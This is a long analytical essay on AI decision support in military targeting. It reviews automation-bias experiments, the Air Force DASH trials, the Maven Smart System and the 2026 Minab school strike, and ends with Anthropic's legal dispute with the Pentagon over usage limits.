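*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education, including training with AI, may explain the cadets' better results. That is plausible, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Being at West Point still predicted automation bias after the researchers accounted for background in AI, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, none of which predicted it. The cause could be the training, the academy's selection of applicants, or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common. The analysis also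 tested only for a steady increase or decrease in automation bias with AI background, so it could not have detected the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn found.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a person. The description made almost no difference to the public sample. The paper treats the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. The cadets were responding to the label, which is sensible if the label reflects honest testing but could mislead them if a supplier or an impatient headquarters overstates how much testing a system has had.

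The new study changes the earlier picture by separating good advice from bad and by showing that results from the public may not apply to future officers. It does not show how experienced targeting staff would perform, because the cadets were mostly in their early twenties. The researchers recommend repeating the test with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

### When the evidence has gone

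People deferred much more often when they could not look at the evidence again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking it as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember how it had been marked. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

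The robot gave random opinions, and it had told participants that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their first answers had been right in 72 per cent of rounds in the laboratory and 65 per cent online, but accuracy fell to 54 and 41 per cent respectively when the robot disagreed.

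In the online experiment, a humanlike appearance made little difference. People reversed their answers 68 per cent of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65 per cent of the time when the disagreement appeared in a text box. Initial confidence mattered more, as people who reversed an answer had rated their confidence in it at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs.

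Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their memory game to resemble military target identification, so their percentages do not show how often officers defer. Their drone participants had only a fading memory to rely on, whereas the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. An analyst who receives a name and a score without the underlying intercepts is more like the drone participants. More time would help that analyst only if there were also evidence to examine.

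### Explanations and moral advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes the largest experiments on military personnel, which used a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. The two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants showed strong algorithm aversion rather than deference, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. A reader's summary on the same page adds that the experiments compared AI with human analysts, and that the second showed participants three pieces of source data.

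This seems to conflict with reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds. Another reader who noticed this wondered whether participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching. Conditions in Gaza may also explain the difference. According to the officers, the military had already given permission to adopt the lists, and superiors were demanding more targets. An officer could distrust the software and still approve what it proposed.

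Aversion is also different from skill at catching errors. A reviewer who distrusts every machine nomination will stop some wrong strikes but will also reject valid targets, which raises both *k* and *d* in the model. Reviewers add the most when they can distinguish wrong nominations from valid ones.

Explanations should help reviewers catch errors, but only if they include something reviewers can check. If software flags a clinic because an old database lists it as a barracks, an explanation that cites the database will make the error more persuasive. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs push users to verify outputs independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

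Advice can also shift judgements that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill 4 million.

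After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same for the robot adviser (20 of 41) and the human adviser (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again, with 16 of the 30 returning to their original choice. Some may have changed only because the researchers asked again, since no group reconsidered without advice. Still, the result is worrying for proportionality judgements, where officers also have no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. If the last recommendation carries the most weight, whoever sets the order of the advice has some influence over the decision.

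The Australian Army Research Centre reports a project that observed participants' choices in realistic simulations instead of surveying them. Its findings suggest that people may sometimes give no weight to a decision-support system's data.

### Software against human staffs in the DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared software with human staffs in a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Both produced *courses of action*, or plans for carrying out a task with the forces available. After the first trial, in 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

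The task in the second trial, in the summer of 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for each already identified target. Six companies and a military team had two weeks to build their tools. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds, were about as accurate as human-only teams, and generated 30 times as many options.

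Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the wider programme, was more cautious. He said that software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human staff had produced three in 16 minutes. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software selecting an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An officer would need to know the weapon and check the forecast to catch that error.

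The volume of output also makes review difficult. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one tool's output. Before a proposed correction, 70 per cent of one algorithm's recommendations were valid; at that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. A staff could request only the best three options per problem, but the software's ranking would then determine which options the commander saw.

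#### The 97 and 48 per cent figures

The third trial, in September 2025, used broader problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of those from the best tool were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account. Human staffs typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

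These figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the staffs under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, and people forgot some of it, while the software retained all of it. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

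The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Henley does not say who scored them or whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. The organisers simulated bad weather by hand, so the trial was a weak test of the kind of error Claude had described. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (outputs a model makes up), but that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

In a further trial in July 2026, a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew, and developers received immediate measurements of each run. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, includes no viability or error rates.

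Other tests of planning software have been less favourable. Military Strategy Magazine reported that, in experiments with staff officers at the US Army War College, language models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. Such findings become outdated quickly because each generation of models is considerably stronger than the last.

#### From planning to targeting

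The DASH results show that software can produce workable plans much faster than a staff can, at least with well-prepared data. They are poor evidence about target identification, because a workable plan can still send a bomb to the wrong house. Planners can check against known figures whether an aircraft has enough fuel or a weapon suits the weather, but an analyst who nominates a house as a target has to establish who is inside and what they are doing, often from incomplete surveillance.

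Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Good results do not always carry over either. The 97 per cent figure is not an estimate of the share of correct nominations, and the published trial results do not include a measure of *k*. In Ohlund's own framework, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Speeding up that step could leave less time for identification if commanders come to expect the whole process to move as fast.

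### How real review differs

About half of the AI's recommendations in the cadet study were wrong, far more than a force would accept in the field. Reviewers of a good targeting system might see one error in 50, which would give them much less reason to stay alert. Lyell and Coiera's finding that consistently accurate automation produces more bias suggests that these reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors.

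Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer reviewing a nomination usually sees the software's answer first, which makes an independent judgement harder. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the AI's recommendation appears. That could help in targeting too, though it would take some time.

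The cadets finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes. Nobody in these experiments reviewed hundreds of cases in a shift, so the results cannot show how *k* changes after eight hours or at the end of a month of war. The cadet study also could not measure errors of omission, where software raises no alert and a person fails to notice the problem. In targeting, the problem could be a school missing from the no-strike list.

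An enemy would make the task harder by hiding, planting false signals and imitating civilian behaviour. Real deaths could make reviewers more cautious or less. Participants in the drone simulation were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies, and the Israeli personnel were most wary of AI when many civilians were at risk. But nobody in the simulations had lost friends to the other side, as the officers using Lavender had.

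The experiments' most important limitation may be that they lack a chain of command. A participant who rejects the AI's advice does not have to explain the decision to a superior who wants more targets by nightfall. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that standing procedures could tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, which would be an institutional failure even if no individual had automation bias. The Israeli officers' accounts of hurried approvals in Gaza come from within a real chain of command, but they offer no controlled comparison.

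A closer test would have a trained targeting cell work full shifts in an exercise, with a commander pressing for output and a few known errors hidden among the nominations. The researchers could compare how many errors the cell caught at 50 nominations a day and at 500.

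## The 2026 war with Iran: a thousand targets in a day and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American targeting staff faced conditions that the experiments had left out, including real deaths, a deadline and superiors who wanted results. They used Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's project for searching drone video. One of the first day's targets was a primary school that US records listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

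### How Maven Smart System works

Maven Smart System displays intelligence from many sources on a single map. The version at Central Command, which ran the US campaign, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Such a system can combine sources including drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult these in separate systems and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that his staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

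Computer vision models first scan satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. There are too many images for analysts to search by hand. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites.

A target can also enter Maven without a new detection. Armed forces keep libraries of fixed sites, such as bases and airfields, that intelligence agencies have compiled over many years. These sites are already labeled when they enter Maven, so the quality of the computer vision may not affect whether the label is right.

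Once a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other units that could strike it by factors such as time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work previously took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024, although the Pentagon has since barred the company in a dispute over how the military may use its models. According to the Arms Control Association, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful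 lessons of the Minab school bombing*, from a British campaign group, cites a report that Maven also drafts a legal justification for each strike. If so, a military lawyer may start from a written case for the strike, which makes independent judgement harder.

It is unclear how much of this the military used in Iran. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how Claude had helped select targets there.

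People approve Maven's output at several points. An analyst validates the label, an officer accepts or changes the proposed weapon, and someone with the authority orders the strike. For deliberate targets, lawyers and commanders also review the target folder. The ranking of targets is harder to check. When the list is too long for anyone to examine in full, its order largely determines which targets a commander considers.

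CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence covers speed and staffing, such as a 20-person cell that matched output that took 2,000 people in 2003, but it gives no error rate.

### What the 86 seconds measure

The figure of about 86 seconds per decision is a day divided by 1,000 targets, so it measures only the average interval between strikes.

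Stanley and the White House both put the campaign's total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. That interval is about three times as long as the first day's because US forces struck fewer targets per day, so it isn't evidence that reviewers became more careful.

Staff had also prepared many of the first day's targets before the war began. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account. It is based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. In a passage that Drone Wars UK quotes, those officials said that more than a thousand potential targets needed reassessment and approval, and that staff matched sites from the target library in days, a task that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

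If the work took four days, a team of 100 people working ten hours a day would have had four hours of staff time for each of 1,000 targets, while a team of 20 would have had 48 minutes. Both are far longer than 86 seconds, but several specialists have to share that time, and the time spent on a particular target could differ greatly from the average. Staff could have spent days on a command bunker and almost no time on a minor naval building.

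Bloomberg's account contains better evidence of haste than the 86-second figure. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and work out how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven.

How much of the tempo was due to software is also uncertain. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven. It also quotes an unnamed official who credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Multiplied together, those gains match the reported growth from under 100 targets a day to 5,000. But the campaign averaged 342 a day and after three weeks had settled to between 300 and 500, according to CSIS figures that Pigman cites. The supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets probably limited the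 campaign more than the software did. Israel had struck about 750 targets a day at the start of the Gaza war, when it could draw on its target bank, so a large air force with a long prepared list can reach such numbers briefly.

Breaking Defense reports that peak daily use of Maven rose 45-fold, to about 20 billion tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process, so the figure measures computing activity, not how closely anyone examined a target.

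### The school and its dead

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Air strikes across the country began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International (2026). A resident told the organisation that at around 10 a.m. staff started calling parents to ask them to collect their children, and the provincial governor said the missiles struck at 10.45.

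Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180:

- Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy.
- Iranian authorities told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).
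- Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

Some of these totals differ because they count different people. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, cited a total of 156 in November, and the Iranian news agency Mehr reported his breakdown: at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to fetch their children, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. Counting only pupils and teachers would give 146.

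The Iranian figures are harder to explain. Early reports from Iranian health officials put the total at just over 165 dead, most of them children. The later figure of 168 children may be a similar total for all the dead, relabelled as children, but that is a guess. There was still no final accounting when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack four months later. In every count, most of the dead were children, and Bloomberg calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

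### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

At least one US intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Targeting staff rely on that database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility in 2026. Central Command officers then created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch cites.

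A later New York Times report, summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, said targeting staff had worked from seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. The imagery may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, or staff may have used it only to locate the building.

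The New Arab reports that three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Yet the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale information. Both accounts could be right if the warnings appeared in a program other than Maven, or if staff dismissed them because they assumed that Maven would flag anything serious.

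The administration set the deadline, wanting an overwhelming first strike that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority for Central Command. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

A first-day deadline artificially raises *d*, the chance that review loses a valid target, because a target that misses the deadline drops off that day's list. But if the building in Minab had really been naval, it would still have been there on the second day, and delaying the strike would have done the force little harm.

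None of the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory. Officials blamed the lack of review on staff cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk to one person, from ten according to Bloomberg or 16 according to ProPublica. It is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about this building, but the specialists' job included mapping a target's civilian surroundings.

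Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts, according to The Decoder. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### The inquiries and their slow pace

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike, and by early March a preliminary review had found that it probably was. But President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had done it, The Intercept (2026) reported. By June the military had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a Guard base, according to Airwars. In July Trump said that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened.

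Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered a full investigation into the strike in March. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff they intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian news site 72news reported that the causes of the strike remained undisclosed.

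The House's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The Senate's draft has similar language. The Pentagon can postpone the House deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished.

Most of what outsiders know about the inquiry therefore comes from unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg they could share only part of it. Their account deserves some weight because they were directly involved, but they may also have an interest in how blame is divided among the command, the intelligence agencies, Hegseth's cuts and a contractor.

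The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September 2026, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the school strike and another US attack on the same day amounted to war crimes. It said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, but the case on verification is strong. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets, and looking at a recent satellite image of a fixed building is plainly feasible for the US military.

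The Pentagon has faced hostile legislation, criticism from members of Congress who support civilian protection, and a war-crimes finding over the strike. These came too late to affect the campaign, in which US forces struck about 12,000 more targets after the first day.

### Whether AI was a cause

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the strike on humans, not AI. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine. RUSI also considers it a human error.

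They are probably right about where the error began. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that computer vision mistook a school for a barracks. The false label predated Claude's role in Maven by years, and any force using the same database could have made the same mistake with paper maps. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no reporting has established that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

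A system can also pass on an error it did not create, and the evidence that Maven did harm in this way is stronger. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to detect inconsistencies in the intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

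Both positions could be accurate. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. The software can then work as specified while nobody checks the data, because the staff think the software does it and the supplier thinks the staff do.

Maven may also have contributed by making the first day's target list possible. If staff had needed hours for work they did in minutes, they might have had to propose fewer targets and might have left out a minor site in Minab. But the Guard's navy was a priority, so planners could have picked the site anyway.

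More strikes also produce more errors at the same error rate. Drone Wars UK calculates that a 1 per cent failure rate at 1,000 targets a day would mean ten incidents of civilian harm daily. That overstates the likely number for most of the war, because only the first day is known to have reached that pace. At the campaign's average pace, the same failure rate would mean three or four incidents a day, or 130 over the 38 days. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the Pentagon has published no measured rate.

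### Why a chain of reviewers can miss the same error

Under US doctrine, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all handle a target. A mistake like Minab should be very unlikely with that many reviewers, but only if they have different evidence.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated labels and that four people check each target. If each reviewer independently had an even chance of noticing an outdated label, only about one of the 20 would get past all four. But if they all read the same database entry, and nothing in it looked wrong, all 20 would get through, and a fifth reviewer reading that entry would not help. One analyst who had recent satellite photographs and recognised 80 per cent of the changed sites would miss only four.

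Later checks also rely on the false label. The lawyer correctly concludes that a Revolutionary Guard naval facility is a military objective. The planner who estimates collateral damage expects sailors and clerks inside, not pupils, and so forecasts few civilian deaths. Both conclusions are reasonable given the record, and they make the target folder look more complete.

Software that fuses data can add to this false reassurance. A target's label may depend on a single old entry even when the map draws on more than 150 inputs, because the others may concern roads, weather or the position of friendly aircraft. A user who sees the target on that map may assume that many of the inputs support its label. Showing when somebody last confirmed each fact would help reviewers more than adding another data feed.

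### The case for automatic checks

The Minab error could be an argument for more automation. A program could compare every proposed target with public maps, lists of schools and hospitals, and recent commercial satellite images, and hold back any target where these sources conflict with the military record. The school operated openly and its playground was visible in satellite images, so such a check would probably have caught the mistake.

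It would also take little time. If the program flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets and an analyst spent an hour on each, the extra work would take 50 hours, or one ten-hour day for five people. In the model's terms, the force would raise *k*, the share of errors that review catches, and lose very few valid targets.

Palantir added something similar after the strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging, but the account does not include the number of errors caught or missed. Rechecking the same file may reveal an old date or conflicting entries, but the software needs outside evidence to correct a record that is consistently wrong.

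The reported warnings in the target-development platform are a more serious objection. If CNN's sources are right, staff had already received software warnings to re-verify old intelligence but carried on because they were in a hurry. They could ignore another warning too. A check that blocks the strike until a named officer clears it would be harder to ignore, although officers under pressure might clear targets in bulk.

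Public maps of a small Iranian town may be incomplete, and an enemy could register a missile depot as a school. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that adversaries will corrupt the data on which military AI depends, and that mixing commercial and open-source material with secret intelligence is risky. If a check against public data can only hold back a strike, a false entry may make the force lose time or, at worst, a valid target, but it won't cause the force to bomb a school.

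Another danger is that staff will treat an unflagged target as one the software has cleared. Before the strike, some wrongly believed that Maven checked for outdated intelligence. Now that it does some of this checking, they have better reason to rely on it instead of checking for themselves. Planting outdated records among real nominations would show how large this effect is.

Automatic checks of this kind would not justify removing the person who approves a strike, because they would increase only the software's power to stop an attack.

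### The official position and the September hearing

Cooper has said that AI helps his staff sift large amounts of data, but that people always make the final decision on what to strike and when. Palantir likewise maintains that its software does not make lethal decisions. Stanley told a conference in Washington that humans and machines both make mistakes, and that a team in which each checks the other should make fewer.

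On the published evidence, the official claim that humans make the final decisions is true even of the Minab strike. Target approval remained a human task, and nobody has reported a direct link between Maven's list and the Tomahawks. The claim matters for responsibility because it means commanders cannot blame the software for the choice. But it does not show how well anyone checked the target. When members of Congress asked about the strike in March, they asked specifically whether a human had verified the target's accuracy, Military Times reported.

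Stanley's argument depends on the staff and the software each having separate information to check the other against. At Minab, both appear to have relied on the same record, and some of the staff thought the software was checking it. When two reviewers each leave the checking to the other, the review is worse than if one person did it knowing that nobody else would.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Earlier that year, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, told a newspaper that approval could become a formality if people simply relied on the machine. The school strike partly supports these warnings because it shows that a target can pass through an approval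 process without anyone establishing what it is, but a slower process using the same database might also have failed.

### The Chinese cargo ship

Two days after the hearing, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described a different kind of error. During the war that spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that the report was false.

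An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which summarises CNN's account. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with open-source material and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN's sources did not make clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and nothing in the reports connects it to Maven.

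The format probably made the error harder to catch. Commanders received a document that looked like any other and treated it as accurate. Israeli commanders had a similar problem before 2023, when the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. The first reader would have known what to verify if a label had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo.

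According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, officials examined the report more closely before the boarding, realised that AI had produced its contents and stopped the operation. Conditions for this check were better than for the one at Minab. A cargo ship is slow and easy to follow, and a boarding takes time to prepare, so a second look risked very little. Officials also went back to the material behind the claim instead of relying on the finished report.

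The four sources are anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command, where the intelligence originated, had commented. The headline claim that AI almost started a war goes further than the evidence, since a boarding could have ended in a diplomatic protest. But even a small chance of fighting between the United States and China can justify review. Suppose a wrongful boarding had a 1 per cent chance of causing a clash, and the clash would mean a loss to the United States of 10,000 times *V*, the value of one successful operation. The expected loss from escalation alone would be 100*V*. In the model's starting case, the force would drop its check only if the expected loss from an error were below 2.25*V*.

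A force cannot always recognise such a case in advance, because the false report that prompts the operation may also hide what is at stake. Here the ship's nationality was known, which was reason enough for a slower procedure whatever the cargo. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that the US military had no common rules for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets.

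## Pressure from suppliers, courts and treaty talks, 2024 to 2026

In the cases so far, when a wrong strike had consequences, they mostly came from the government that carried it out or from an ally. Software companies, courts and other states can also impose consequences, though often for a whole practice rather than a particular strike.

### The terms Anthropic would not drop

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Under the terms described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, as Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could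 not alter a model or shut it down once the military had it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials, in his "speed wins" memorandum, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract.

Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. His main objection was that current models were too unreliable to select and engage targets without human involvement. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it had not accepted.

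This refusal did not cover decision-support systems. Under Anthropic's terms, Maven could use Claude to rank a thousand targets a day if a person approved each strike, however brief the review. The statement defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop "entirely", so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have objected to a weapon that a person only monitors.

Hegseth had met Amodei two days before the statement. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security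 and the second as essential.

Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Both orders allowed a transition of up to six months, so Claude was still in Pentagon systems when the United States attacked Iran the next day.

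Even so, the two sides kept negotiating. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not add rules of its own. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system leaves commanders uncertain whether the system will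 work when they need it.

Michael told the court, for example, that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea for uses like missile defence, where a crew may have a minute to fire. But a fixed ban on a use doesn't require a call, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

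The democratic argument is stronger, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A company can also change its limits for commercial reasons, as Google did when it dropped its ban on weapons work.

Requiring that use be "lawful" does little to limit autonomy in weapons, because the main American rule on autonomy in conventional weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A contract for any lawful use therefore lets the Pentagon decide how much human approval to require. The Pentagon could not waive Anthropic's ban by itself, which explains both why the company valued the ban and why the Pentagon would not accept it.

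### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising official policy. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin also held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic across the whole government and among private contractors.

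The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided two to one on 25 September. The statute at issue in the California case defines a supply chain risk as something an "adversary" may do to a system, while the one at issue in Washington refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority concluded that the second statute requires no bad motive, and that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought both statutes required malice, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

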